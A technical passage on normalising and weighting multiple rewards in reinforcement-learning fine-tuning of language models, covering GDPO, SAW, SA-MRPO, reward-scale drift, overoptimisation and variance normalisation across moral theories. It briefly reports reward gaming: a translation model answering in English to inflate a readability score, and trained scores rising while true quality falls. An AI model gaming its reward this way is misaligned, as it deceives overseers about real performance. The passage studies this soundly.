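Teams that normalise each reward can still set weights, which multiply the normalised advantages. Liu and colleagues tested whether these weights worked as intended by training DeepSeek-R1-7B with the correctness weight fixed at 1 and the length weight lowered. Reducing the length weight to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on AIME by at most 1.3 percentage points with either GRPO or GDPO. The share clearly rose only at 0.25.

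They attribute this to difficulty, since the model can learn to write shorter answers much more easily than to solve harder problems. GDPO's stretching of lopsided rewards may also contribute. If length counts twice as much as correctness because 15 of 16 answers are short, halving its weight only makes the two about equal.

A conditioned reward, which gave the model the length point only if its answer was also correct, worked better. With GDPO, conditioning raised accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%. It also raised the share of overlong answers from 0.2% to 12.3%, still far below the 85.6% before training. With GRPO, accuracy rose from 50.2% to 53.3% and the share of overlong answers from 2.1% to 29.2%. Lowering the length weight from 1 to 0.25 now steadily increased the share of overlong answers, as expected.

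The possible outcomes show why conditioning the reward helps. With a plain sum and a length weight w, a correct but long answer gets 1 and a wrong but short one gets w, so they tie when the weights are equal. With the conditioned reward, a short correct answer gets 1 + w, a long correct answer gets 1, and a wrong answer gets 0. This order holds for every positive w and under any rescaling of the two rewards. The team still uses w to decide how much brevity matters among correct answers, but no longer has to work out how much brevity would make up for a mistake.

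*What Broke & Why* reports similar results. In its run logs, four attempts to train an agent with GDPO or a variant of it all failed to beat a baseline that combined the rewards into one gated score. Plain GDPO was used with five rewards, and the paper attributes its failure to normalising them all, which diluted the correctness signal. This is consistent with the 1/√K result, which gives each of five uncorrelated rewards a correlation of only 0.45 with the advantage. The paper recommends counting secondary rewards only when the answer is correct. However, one of the four runs ran out of memory, so its failure is not evidence against normalisation.

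Conditioning is harder with learned rewards because "correct" becomes a cutoff on a score, so we have to choose a level instead of an exchange rate. In the car example, suppose helpfulness counts only if harmlessness is at least 1. A now gets 0, and B wins with 6.2. With a cutoff of 1.5, B gets only its 1.2 points for harmlessness, and C wins with 3.9. If the harmlessness scores were all 10 points higher, every answer would pass and A would win.

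The value given to answers that fail the test also matters. Liu and colleagues set the conditioned reward for these answers to 0, the lowest value of their length reward. A learned helpfulness score has no lowest value, so using 0 there has the same weakness as Qwen's fixed caps. If ordinary answers score well below 0, an answer that fails the harmlessness test can get a higher reward than one that passes.

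### Tests on learned rewards

Dividing a learned reward by its standard deviation can make the trained model worse. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 user prompts with a Bradley–Terry-style reward model. Removing this division from GRPO raised the model's win rate from 48.7% to 52.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of instruction-following, and from 61.1% to 68.1% on a creative writing test. It made little difference on mathematics problems with a reward of 0 or 1.

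They explain this by treating each score as true quality plus noise. When the answers are about equally good, most of the spread in scores is noise, and dividing by that spread turns tiny differences into full-sized advantages. A program that checks a mathematical answer has no such noise. In the tool-calling test, dropping the same term left the model with no correctly formatted answers. The two results are consistent because that test used two exact rewards with different ranges, while this one used a single noisy reward.

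Normalising several learned rewards separately should make the noise problem worse. In the pancake example, GRPO divides by the spread of the total, which comes almost entirely from helpfulness, so the meaningless harmlessness gaps stay small. GDPO and MO-GRPO divide the harmlessness gaps by their own spread, which makes them as influential as the helpfulness gaps.

Normalised sums can still be useful with a learned reward. In another experiment, Li and colleagues added a standardised quality score to a standardised measure of how much an answer differed in meaning from the other samples. This raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 48.7% with ordinary GRPO on quality alone to 53.2%, and the number of distinct answers on a test of variety from 2.1 to 5.2. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) reports a similar success in image generation. Training only on faithfulness to the prompt lowered PickScore, a learned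 model of which images people prefer, and training only on PickScore lowered faithfulness, but training on both with GDPO raised both.

Ichihara and colleagues ran the most direct tests with learned rewards. They trained three small language models to translate English into readable Japanese, rewarding accuracy with BLEURT, a learned metric, and readability with a formula. The readability scores varied more, so training with GRPO mainly improved readability. Llama-3.2-3B learned to avoid difficult Japanese words by answering in English. Its readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90, but BLEURT fell from 0.65 to 0.60, and GPT-4o-mini, acting as judge, preferred its translations to the untrained model's only 35.6% of the time. With MO-GRPO, readability rose from 0.67 to 0.69 and BLEURT from 0.65 to 0.66, and the judge preferred the new translations 68.8% of the time.

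A similar failure occurred in Chinese, where 68.7% of the GRPO model's outputs were not in Chinese, compared with 5.6% for MO-GRPO. When Ichihara and colleagues added a large penalty for using the wrong language, GRPO's share of non-Chinese outputs fell to 1.2%, and its win rate against the untrained model rose from 33.2% to 71.5%. MO-GRPO's win rate was 71.7% without the penalty and 74.0% with it. Normalising the rewards therefore raised the win rate about as much as repairing the readability measure with the penalty, and doing both added little.

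Ichihara and colleagues also trained models to follow instructions, using a learned reward model that tends to prefer long answers and a rule that rewards staying close to a reference length. GRPO raised Qwen2.5-3B's score on the learned reward from 5.55 to 5.81 and lowered its length score from 0.42 to 0.36. MO-GRPO barely changed either score, ending at 5.51 and 0.44. They consider this the best outcome when two important rewards conflict. Equal influence would produce this result, but a team that cared more about quality than length would gain little from the training. They acknowledge that equal coefficients can be a problem when priorities differ, for example between safety and style, and suggest adding weights to the normalised rewards.

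Sampling two translations per prompt worked nearly as well as sampling six. MO-GRPO scored 0.68 on BLEURT with two samples and 0.69 with six, while its readability score was 0.75 with two and 0.76 with six. With two samples, the method ignores how far apart the translations score on each reward and learns only from pairs on which the rewards agree, so the sizes of those differences seem to have mattered little in this task.

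In a final comparison, Ichihara and colleagues replaced each group's statistics with a fixed mean and variance, estimated once on translation data from 2021. This also prevented the model from exploiting the readability score, and MO-GRPO was only slightly better. They conclude that a reasonable scale matters more than normalising within each group. But the statistics were different in other translation data and varied between subject areas, which they report made learning with fixed values unstable.

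## How reward scales shift during training

A frozen reward model always gives the same answer the same score. But the policy's answers change during training, so the mean and spread of their scores change too. If a team normalises each reward using statistics from those answers, the rate at which one reward trades off against another also changes.

### Why each reward moves at its own pace

Let t = 1/β, so that a larger t means a weaker KL penalty. Under the optimal policy for a total reward r, the average of reward k changes with t at the rate

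dE[rₖ]/dt = Cov(rₖ, r),

where the covariance is taken over the current policy's answers. A reward rises quickly if it varies a lot among those answers and tends to agree with the total. It falls if it tends to disagree.

Suppose two independent rewards are normally distributed with standard deviations of 2 and 1, and the team adds them with equal weights. Their covariances with the sum are 4 and 1, so training raises the first reward by four points for every point it raises the second. With normal distributions, the standard deviations would stay the same throughout training, but a real policy eventually runs short of better answers, and its scores bunch together.

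The car question shows the bunching. The table compares two policies. The reference policy gives all four answers equally often, and the policy trained on the raw sum at β = 1 gives A 84% of the time. The deviations weight each answer by its probability.

| | Reference policy | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Mean helpfulness | 3.75 | 7.48 |
| Deviation of helpfulness | 3.03 | 1.27 |
| Mean harmlessness | 1.28 | 0.20 |
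| Deviation of harmlessness | 0.80 | 0.47 |
| λ implied by the deviations | 3.80 | 2.71 |

The spread of helpfulness scores has shrunk proportionally more than that of harmlessness scores. If the team normalised with the trained policy's statistics, one point of harmlessness would count as much as 2.71 points of helpfulness instead of 3.80, and B's lead over A would fall from 1.56 helpfulness points to 0.26.

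Learning also slows as the spread narrows. In the example, helpfulness rises by 6.9 points per unit of t at the start of the run but only 1.0 by the end. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this for policy-gradient training. The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to V^(−1/3), where V is the variance of the scores under the initial policy, averaged over prompts. An eightfold drop in variance therefore doubles this lower bound.

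One experiment trained Pythia, a 2.8-billion-parameter language model, against several reward models put on a common scale. A separate reward model stood in for human judgement and supplied the "true" reward. One of the reward models used for training ranked every pair of answers correctly but gave them similar scores, with a variance of 0.11. It raised the true reward much more slowly than reward models that ranked only 59% to 66% of Pythia's own pairs correctly but had variances between 0.31 and 0.63. In longer runs, however, the true reward levelled off sooner with the less accurate reward models and sometimes fell.

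The variance of a reward model's scores depends on the policy as well as on the reward model, so a reward model that gives clearly different scores to a policy's early answers may give nearly the same score to its later ones.

### When the policy outruns the scorer's data

Scores can also keep rising after the answers have stopped improving. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by using a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human annotators. They trained smaller reward models on its choices and optimised policies against those. They shifted each reward model's scores so that the initial policy averaged 0, since the scores have no natural zero.

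As the policy moved away from its starting point, the smaller models' scores rose roughly in line with d, the square root of the KL divergence. Normally distributed scores would do the same. If their standard deviation is s, the optimal policy raises the mean by s²/β at a divergence of s²/(2β²), so the gain is s·√2·d. The true score instead followed

d·(a − b·log d),

which rises, peaks where log d = a/b − 1, and then falls. The constant b depended on the size of the reward model being optimised.

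Part of the discrepancy is plain selection on noise. Gao and colleagues show that if a score is the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, an answer that scores one point above average is truly better by only

Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(noise))

points. Suppose harmlessness starts with a true variance of 4 and a noise variance of 1. A point of score is then worth 0.8 of a real point. If training reduces the true variance to 1 and the noise stays as it was, a point is worth only 0.5. The exchange rate in real terms has changed, although the team hasn't touched either the reward model or the weights.

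Two reward models trained on different amounts of data will probably become unreliable at different distances from the reference policy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove that, in a simplified model, the achievable true gain is at most about

s·√(2·min(K, log(pM))),

where K is the KL divergence, M the number of comparisons, and p the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Beyond a divergence of about log(pM), moving further brings little real gain and risks a loss. If the helpfulness model learned from 300,000 comparisons and the harmlessness model from 10,000, the two limits differ by log 30, or 3.4, provided p is the same for both. Between those limits the policy could still earn real helpfulness while its harmlessness scores became increasingly untrustworthy.

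Their experiments used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the source of truth and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best true gain grew almost exactly with √(log M) for the smallest of three reward models, although log M fitted nearly as well. They picked or reweighted answers from a fixed model, so the results don't show how closely a policy in training would follow the same law.

### Frozen, running and per-group statistics

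A team that normalises has to decide which answers supply the statistics, and no choice keeps everything constant.

| Source of the mean and deviation | What stays constant | What drifts |
|---|---|---|
| The reference policy's answers, measured once | The exchange rate in score points | Each reward's influence on training |
| The current batch | Each reward's spread across the batch | The exchange rate |
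| The current group of answers to one prompt | Each reward's spread on every prompt where it varies | The exchange rate, from prompt to prompt and over time |

With frozen statistics, a reward affects the updates less as the policy's answers come to score alike on it. This is usually what a team wants if its weights express how much real differences matter, since small remaining differences should count for little. Frozen statistics fail if they come from answers too different from the ones the policy now writes.

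Running statistics keep a reward at full strength as its spread narrows, but they also weaken the KL penalty relative to the reward. In the car example, the deviation of helpfulness falls from 3.03 to 1.27, so dividing by the current deviation makes each helpfulness gap 2.4 times as large as before. If β stays fixed, the penalty restrains the policy less as its answers converge.

Normalising with statistics from a single prompt has another odd effect. If the policy narrows its answers to B and C, the two rewards may disagree about which is better. With equal weights, their normalised gaps then cancel however often the policy gives each answer, as they did when GDPO compared only two answers, so the combined reward favours neither B nor C.

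Early work on language models normalised rewards with fixed statistics. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) normalised its reward model to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on answers from the reference policy, to keep the scale consistent across training. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) used the reward model's log-odds as the reward, in a repeatable cycle of collecting comparisons, fitting a reward model and training the policy. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) described earlier work as shifting rewards to average zero on every prompt, which fixes the zero point but not the unit. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) instead normalises rewards using the mean and standard deviation of each batch of the current policy's answers. All of these had only one reward to scale, so a drifting unit changed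 the strength of training but not the relative weights of different rewards.

Researchers at DeepMind had met moving scales earlier, in game-playing agents whose scores grew by orders of magnitude as they improved. Their method of 2016, PopArt, normalises the targets of a value network (the part that predicts future reward) with running statistics. Whenever the mean and deviation change from μ and σ to μ′ and σ′, it replaces the last layer's weights W and offset b with

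W′ = σW/σ′ and b′ = (σb + μ − μ′)/σ′,

so that the network's predictions in the original units stay exactly the same. PopArt protects what the network has already learned from a change of scale. It doesn't say how much two differently scaled rewards should count against each other.

### A pass-or-fail reward near its ceiling

Drift is easiest to calculate for a reward that is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. If a share p of answers pass, the reward's standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). If the pass rate rises from 50% to 99% during training, the standard deviation falls from 0.5 to 0.0995. Dividing the reward by its standard deviation then makes the gap between a pass and a failure grow from 2 to about 10, so a failure counts roughly five times as much relative to the other rewards, if their spreads haven't changed.

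Normalizing rewards with each group's own statistics makes their effect uneven across prompts. If one of 16 answers fails, its advantage is −3.87 and each of the others gets +0.26 (dividing by 16 in the variance). If none fails, the reward has no effect on that prompt.

The share of groups with both passes and failures depends on the pass rate. If each answer has an independent 99% chance of passing, 15% of groups of 16 contain a failure. At a 90% pass rate, 81% do. The average squared advantage is 1 in any group whose rewards vary, so by this measure a reward that 90% of answers already earn keeps 81% of its maximum influence, even though its raw variance has fallen to 0.09, or 36% of the maximum.

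Normalisation magnifies rare failures, and whether this is a fault depends on how serious the failures are. A developer may reasonably not care much if one answer in a hundred is badly formatted, but may welcome the magnification if one in a hundred helps somebody build a weapon.

### Reweighting by relative spread

Two methods from 2026 reduce the weight of rewards that the policy has mostly learned. *SAW* (Stage-Aware Dynamic Weighting; He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) gives each reward a weight proportional to its standard deviation divided by its mean over the current batch. For a pass-or-fail reward, this ratio is √((1 − p)/p), where p is the share of answers that pass. The ratio is 3 when 10% of answers pass, 1 at 50% and about 0.1 at 99%. A team can apply the weights to the raw rewards before GRPO or to the separately normalised advantages of GDPO.

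They first trained Qwen2.5 models to call tools, with the same format and correctness rewards Liu and colleagues used to test GDPO. The table gives overall accuracy on a standard function-calling test.

| Method | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 31.25% | 34.57% |
| GRPO | 32.55% | 36.27% |
| GRPO with SAW | 33.53% | 36.35% |
| GDPO | 33.82% | 35.58% |
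| GDPO with SAW | 34.02% | 36.62% |

SAW helped in all four comparisons, by 0.08 to 1.04 percentage points. Each figure is an average over four evaluation runs, which gives little indication of how much the result would vary if He and colleagues repeated the training. SAW also scored slightly higher than a baseline that sets the weights from the gradients of each reward. That baseline made each training step 159% to 189% slower, while SAW made it less than 3% slower.

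A language model rated summaries of Reddit posts from 0 to 10 for quality and for conciseness. SAW raised the combined score from 18.20 to 18.80 with GRPO and from 18.80 to 19.07 with GDPO. The same language model supplied the training rewards, so these gains could include some reward hacking.

SAW needs a meaningful zero, so it suits Bradley–Terry rewards poorly. GDPO divides each reward by its standard deviation, and SAW multiplies the result by the standard deviation over the mean. If both use statistics from the same answers, the standard deviations cancel, leaving the reward divided by its mean. For the four car answers, λ is then 3.75/1.275 = 2.94, and B wins. Adding 10 to every harmlessness score lowers λ to 3.75/11.275 = 0.33, and A wins.

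He and colleagues acknowledge that a shift changes their measure. For rewards that can be negative, they first subtract the lowest possible value. They state that this preserves the order of the rewards' ratios, but a shift can change that order. In the car example, helpfulness has the higher ratio, 0.81 to 0.63, but adding 10 to its scores would cut its ratio to 0.22. For learned rewards with no known minimum, they suggest subtracting the lowest score in the batch. This removes the arbitrary zero, but the new zero depends on the worst answer in each batch.

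### Reweighting by saturation

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, measure directly how close each reward is to its maximum. Their method, SA-MRPO, calculates the saturation of a reward from its average in the batch,

s = (mean − minimum) / (maximum − minimum),

and multiplies the reward's weight by (1 − s)^γ. It applies these weights to GDPO's separate advantages. With γ = 0 it is the same as GDPO, and a larger γ shifts more weight towards rewards with room to improve.

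Suppose 8 of 16 answers are correct and 15 of 16 have the right format, in one group and in the whole batch. One answer is correct but badly formatted. GDPO gives it +1 for correctness and −3.87 for format, a total of −2.87, so training discourages it. Under SA-MRPO, format's weight relative to correctness is (0.0625/0.5)^γ, which is 0.21 when γ = 0.75. The total then has the same sign as 1 − 0.21 × 3.87, which is positive, so training encourages the answer. It does so whenever γ is above log 3.87/log 8, or about 0.65.

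The main test used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, with one reward for a correct answer and another that fell from 1 to 0 as the answer grew from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens. The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks, over two or three training runs per method.

| Method | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 47.8% | 2,212 |
| GRPO | 33.2% | 834 |
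| GDPO | 42.6% | 487 |
| DVAO | 40.0% | 508 |
| SAW | 47.4% | 855 |
| SA-MRPO, γ = 0.75 | 49.9% | 856 |

Most of SA-MRPO's gain over GDPO comes from GDPO making the model less accurate than it was before training. SA-MRPO was 2.5 points more accurate than SAW at almost equal length, but the standard deviation between runs was about 2 points for both methods. GRPO's result is hard to compare because its reward also contained a format term and a KL term.

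Other tests gave smaller gains. On mathematics with Qwen2.5 models, SA-MRPO was more accurate than GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons, each based on a single training run. However, its answers exceeded the length limit more often in 10 of the 15. On programming problems, its programs passed a larger share of test cases on three of four benchmarks.

The exponent γ acts partly as a hand-set exchange rate between correctness and length. On questions from the training collection, raising γ from 0.25 to 1 raised the average correctness reward from 0.476 to 0.540 and lowered the length reward from 0.986 to 0.899. A comparison with GDPO at several lower fixed length weights would show how much of the benefit comes from changing the weights over time. Liu and colleagues found that GDPO hardly responded to moderate changes in the length weight, which suggests that a fixed weight might not be enough, but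 they used a different length reward.

SA-MRPO also requires a minimum and a maximum for every reward, and a learned score has neither. Suppose harmlessness scores average 4. The reward is 90% saturated if the team sets the bounds at −5 and 5, but 70% saturated if it sets them at −10 and 10. With γ = 1, the wider bounds make the reward's weight three times as large. The method also gives too little weight to rare but serious harms. If 99% of answers were safe and 50% were helpful, γ = 1 would divide the weight of safety relative to helpfulness by 50. Wang and colleagues point out that the method doesn't force the policy to keep what it has already learned.

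*DVAO* (2026) gives more weight to rewards with high variance in the group, on the simpler view that they carry a stronger signal. But variance can also come from errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by setting the length reward to zero for a random-looking 30% of answers, which increases both its variance and its apparent room for improvement. Compared with uncorrupted runs, correctness fell by 10.2 percentage points with DVAO, about as much as the entire gain from training. It fell by 5.9 points with GDPO, 2.3 with SAW, and 2.1 or 2.7 with SA-MRPO, depending on γ. Each result comes from a single run. At a corruption rate of 10%, no method lost more than half a point.

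### Reading drift in the training logs

He and colleagues' logs from ordinary GRPO training show asynchronous learning. The correctness reward rose sharply and levelled off around step 25 to 30, when its deviation had become tiny relative to its mean. The format reward stayed near zero during that rise and made most of its gains afterwards. Plotting only the total reward would have hidden this change from one reward to the other. A reward can also level off before the model has mastered the task, as these models still got about two thirds of the function-calling test wrong.

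A team needs to log the raw scores, because a reward normalised by batch statistics averages zero in every batch, whatever the policy does. The useful quantities are each reward's mean, its deviation within prompts, the share of groups in which it doesn't vary, and the implied λ. None of these reveals over-optimisation, since in Gao and colleagues' experiments the score used for training kept rising while the true score fell. Detecting over-optimisation takes fresh human judgements or a scorer that the policy isn't trained on.

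Scoring a fixed set of answers throughout the run also helps separate changes in the policy from changes in the scorer. The fixed answers' scores change only if the scorer does, so if they stay constant while the statistics of the policy's answers drift, the policy has changed.

### Retraining a reward model mid-run

The distinction matters most when a team retrains a reward model during training, as the 2019 work did periodically when it collected new comparisons. Even if the weights suited the old reward model, they may not suit the new one.

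A retrained reward model that gives every answer the same score as the old one can still change the policy if the team normalises it on different answers. Suppose the team divides harmlessness scores by their deviation on the reference policy's answers to the car question, 0.80, and sets the weights so that λ is 1. After retraining the harmlessness model, the team recalculates the deviation on the current policy's answers and gets 0.47. Every normalised harmlessness gap becomes 1.7 times as large, so λ rises to 1.7 and the optimal odds of A over B drop from 6.0 to 2.6.

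Fresh data can also widen the spread of a reward model's scores by making the model better at distinguishing answers. Razin and colleagues compared reward models trained on different mixtures of data, with all scores rescaled to a common scale. On the policy's own answers, the model trained entirely on such answers had a variance of 0.63, against 0.31 for the one trained entirely on other models' answers, so its standard deviation was 1.4 times as large. If a team retrains only its harmlessness model on current answers, that reward's influence could jump similarly, partly because of this improvement.

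A practical remedy is to score the fixed answers with both the old and new reward models, then multiply the new scores by a constant so that the score gaps between answers to the same prompt match the old gaps on average. This preserves the overall trade-off with the other rewards while letting the new model rank individual answers differently. The fixed set should include recent answers as well as old ones, because two models that agree on the reference policy's answers may have quite different scales on the current policy's answers.

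## Normalising value across rival moral theories

Dividing each reward by its standard deviation sets how much influence each one has, but a team still needs a reason to think this is the right amount. Moral philosophers have looked for such a reason while studying how to act when you are unsure which moral theory is correct, a problem with the same structure.

Average utilitarianism judges outcomes by people's average wellbeing, and total utilitarianism judges them by the sum. If a policy halved average wellbeing but quadrupled the population, adopting it would be wrong on the first theory, and rejecting it would be wrong on the second. Someone who finds both theories plausible could choose the option with the highest expected choice-worthiness. An option's choice-worthiness on a theory, V, is the strength of the reasons for choosing it if that theory is true. With credences (degrees of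 belief) p₁ and p₂ in two theories, the expected choice-worthiness of option a is

p₁·V₁(a) + p₂·V₂(a).

This is a weighted sum with credences as the weights, and it has the same weakness as a weighted sum of rewards. Even when a theory ranks gambles as expected utility theory requires, its ranking does not fix the unit of V, just as choices between lotteries did not fix the unit of a reward.

One way to avoid comparing value across theories is to act on whichever theory you find most likely, a rule philosophers call My Favourite Theory. But this rule ignores how much is at stake under each theory. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) describes someone with 51% credence that an option is slightly better than the alternative and 49% credence that it is enormously worse. Someone following My Favourite Theory would still choose that option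 over the alternative. The rule's result also depends on how finely you divide theories, because the leading theory can lose its lead if you count two versions of it separately.

We could instead assume that the theories agree about some simple case, but the choice of case can determine which theory dominates. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, 2020) considers making average and total utilitarianism agree about worlds with one person. In a world of eight billion, giving everyone one more unit of wellbeing would then add eight billion units of value on the total view and one on the average view. Total utilitarianism would decide almost every choice affecting population size, even for someone who thought it unlikely to be true. If the theories agreed about worlds with 10¹⁰⁰ people instead, average utilitarianism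 would decide almost all of these choices.

### Lockhart's equal-range rule

In 2000 Ted Lockhart proposed treating the best available option as equally good on every theory, and the worst as equally bad. This is range normalisation, which economists already knew as the zero-one rule for comparing different people's utilities. Amartya Sen had objected in 1970 that other rules look just as fair. For example, we could set each person's worst option to 0 and scale their utilities to sum to 1 across all options, which equalises the distance from the worst option to the mean. Andrew Sepielli later asked why Lockhart didn't equalise the distance from the mean to the best option.

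Cotton-Barratt and colleagues argue for equal variance. An example shows how it can disagree with equal range:

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Option 4 | Credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.48 |
| Theory 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.52 |

Both theories have a range of 1, so under equal range option 1 scores 0.48, and options 2 and 3 score 0.52 each. Dividing instead by the standard deviations, 0.433 for theory 1 and 0.5 for theory 2, gives option 1 a score of 0.48/0.433 = 1.11 and options 2 and 3 a score of 0.52/0.5 = 1.04 each, so option 1 scores highest. The next table shows how much credence in theory 1 is needed for each rule to select option 1.

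| Quantity made equal | Theory 1 | Theory 2 | Credence required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best minus worst (range) | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Standard deviation | 0.433 | 0.5 | 46% |
| Average gap between two different options | 0.5 | 0.667 | 43% |
| Average distance from the median | 0.25 | 0.5 | 33% |
| Mean minus worst | 0.25 | 0.5 | 33% |
| Best minus mean | 0.75 | 0.5 | 60% |

The two easiest normalisations to reject equalise the distance from the mean to either the best or the worst option. Suppose one theory gives nine of ten options a value of 1 and the tenth a value of 0, while a second gives nine options 0 and one option 1. The best option is 0.1 above the mean on the first theory and 0.9 above it on the second. Equalising these distances would make the first theory count nine times as much as the second, although the gaps between options are the same size on both. Equalising the distance from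 the worst option to the mean has the opposite bias.

The case against equal range uses the example of Sophie, who could lie to a murderer at her door to save her family. She has 1% credence in an absolutist theory on which lying is wrong, and 99% in a form of utilitarianism whose best possible outcome is ten billion happy lives and whose worst is ten billion lives of agony. Equal range makes lying as bad on the first theory as condemning ten billion people to agony is on the second. If her family has four members and each counts as one happy life, saving them is worth 4 units out of a range of 20 billion. Under equal range, Sophie therefore ought not to lie, even if her credence in absolutism were a millionth of one per cent.

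Equal variance makes an absolutist theory less powerful, but it may not be enough to save Sophie's family. If half of all options are wrong on the absolutist theory, a lie is two standard deviations worse than a permissible option. With 1% credence in absolutism, she should lie only if the standard deviation of utilitarian value is below about 198 lives. Variance depends on squared differences, so even very rare options can raise the standard deviation above that if their values are extreme enough. If one option in 10¹⁵ led to one of the two utilitarian extremes, those options alone would make the standard deviation about 316 lives, though they would hardly affect the average gap in utilitarian value between two options.

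Cotton-Barratt and colleagues don't think intuitions about cases can decide between the variance, the average gap and the average distance from the median, so they turn to more formal arguments.

### Two arguments for equal variance

Both arguments start from the "principle of equal say", which is that theories with equal credence should have equal influence over decisions. The principle is harder to apply to reward models. Helpfulness and harmlessness are not rival guesses about a single correct reward, so a team has no credences to use as weights.

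The first argument treats a theory's values for n options as the coordinates of a point in n-dimensional space. A theory that is indifferent between all the options has n equal coordinates, so it lies on a diagonal line, and it has no effect on the decision. The further a theory lies from this line, the more say it has. If the theory's values are vᵢ, with mean m and standard deviation s, its distance from the line is

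√(Σ(vᵢ − m)²) = √n·s.

Since n is the same for every theory, equal distance means equal variance. In the four-option example the distances are 0.87 and 1.

Equal distance means equal variance when we measure distance in a straight line. If we instead add up the differences along each coordinate, it means equal average distance from the median. If we count only the largest difference, it means equal range. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues favour straight-line distance because it treats all directions alike, but they accept that this argument is not enough to establish equal variance.

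The second argument uses the idea of voting power, the chance that one extra vote decides an election. Suppose we know nothing about how credence is divided among theories, and we add a tiny amount ε to the credence in one of them, whose value function is V. This shifts the comparison between options A and B by about ε·|V(A) − V(B)|, so it can reverse their order only if their overall values were closer than that. For tiny ε, the chance that they were so close is proportional to the size of the shift. Giving every theory the same chance of changing a decision therefore means making the average gap between two options the same under every theory.

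How much a theory gains from changing the decision also seems relevant. If the decision switches from B to A, the gain is V(A) − V(B), so the expected gain is proportional to

(V(A) − V(B))².

Averaged over random pairs of options, this is twice the variance, so equal expected gains require equal variance.

The proof assumes particular kinds of initial ignorance. For example, relabelling the options must make no difference, and the presence of one option must give no information about which others are available. The proof also measures each theory's gains in the same normalised units used to make the choice. So it shows that equal variance is the only normalisation that is fair by its own measure, but not that the theories gain equally on some independent scale.

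Cotton-Barratt and colleagues tentatively prefer equal variance because it is the only rule that both arguments can support, and because they find the versions of those arguments that lead to it the most natural. The book *Moral Uncertainty* (2020) calls this method variance voting.

### Which options count

To calculate a variance we need a set of options, and those currently available are an obvious choice. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give an example in which this choice goes wrong. Abdullah awards charitable grants and has four applications. He divides his credence between a utilitarianism that counts all sentient animals and one that counts only humans.

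| Application | All animals count | Only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease of humans and some animals | 15 | 9 |
| Migraine research that injects rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

Suppose he has equal credence in the two theories. Without the migraine application, their standard deviations are 4.1 and 4.5, and eradicating the disease wins. With it, they are 28.4 and 4.8, and cash wins. The migraine research is not the best option under either theory, yet including it changes which grant he awards. Equalising the theories' ranges instead of their standard deviations produces the same reversal.

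They suggest calculating the spread only over options on the Pareto front, which excludes the migraine research. This stops clearly inferior options from affecting equal variance, but it wouldn't have helped in the car example, where all four answers are on the front and removing A still changed the winner.

Normalising within each decision can also lead to cycles, as Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove with three theories.

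| | A | B | C | Credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory R | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.4 |
| Theory S | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Theory T | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.3 |

When only two options are available, normalisation keeps only which one each theory favours, as it did for reward models when a group had two answers. The person therefore chooses B over A (70% of their credence is in theories that favour B), C over B (70%), and A over C (60%).

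They prefer a "broad" version that averages the variance over every decision the person might face. This removes the cycles and allows a decision to matter more on one theory than on another. For example, a follower of Kant considers lying a serious wrong, so whether to tell a lie may matter much more to them than to a utilitarian.

The broad version needs a measure, a rule for how much weight each possible option gets in the variance. The measure used is the person's fundamental prior, the probabilities they would assign before learning anything about the world. If the measure followed their current beliefs, the exchange rate between theories would shift as they learned, and they might choose an option knowing that they would later wish they had chosen another.

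Hardly anyone could calculate this variance. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reply that they are describing what makes a choice correct, not how to make one in practice. A team training a model needs numbers, so the best it can do is approximate the variance using a fixed set of prompts and answers.

### Duplicates and irrelevant details

Stuart Armstrong, who worked on the problem with the same three philosophers, judged equal variance less favourably in *Intertheoretic utility comparison*. He tested several normalisations against properties that a good one might have.

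| Property | Range | Mean to best, or worst to mean | Variance, or average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a theory upside down keeps its scale | Yes | No | Yes |
| Duplicate options make no difference | Yes | No | No |
| Irrelevant details make no difference | Yes | Yes | No |

Equal variance fails the test for duplicates in the four-option example. Each theory assigns options 2 and 3 the same value. If we delete option 3, the two theories have equal standard deviations, so option 2 wins because theory 2 has the higher credence. Option 1 won under equal variance only because option 2 was on the list twice. A measure that divided one option's weight between its duplicates would prevent this, if we could recognise duplicates.

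The test for irrelevant details is easier to pass. Armstrong calculates the variance over complete plans, which specify what to do in every situation. Suppose theory 1 applies only to a choice that arises half the time, and theory 2 only to a choice that arises the other half. If we divide the second situation into two equally likely cases, according to the colour of ink in a document, a random plan can choose differently for each colour, so the results partly cancel and theory 2's variance is halved. Normalising then makes theory 2 count 41% more, even though the ink colour is irrelevant. The broad version of equal variance avoids this because it averages the variances of separate decisions, so two situations that each have a 25% chance together contribute as much as one with a 50% chance.

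Equal range has all three properties, though Armstrong finds it conceptually odd that the worst possible plan should affect the scale. He prefers to use the distance from the mean to the best, because an agent's task is to do better than choosing at random.

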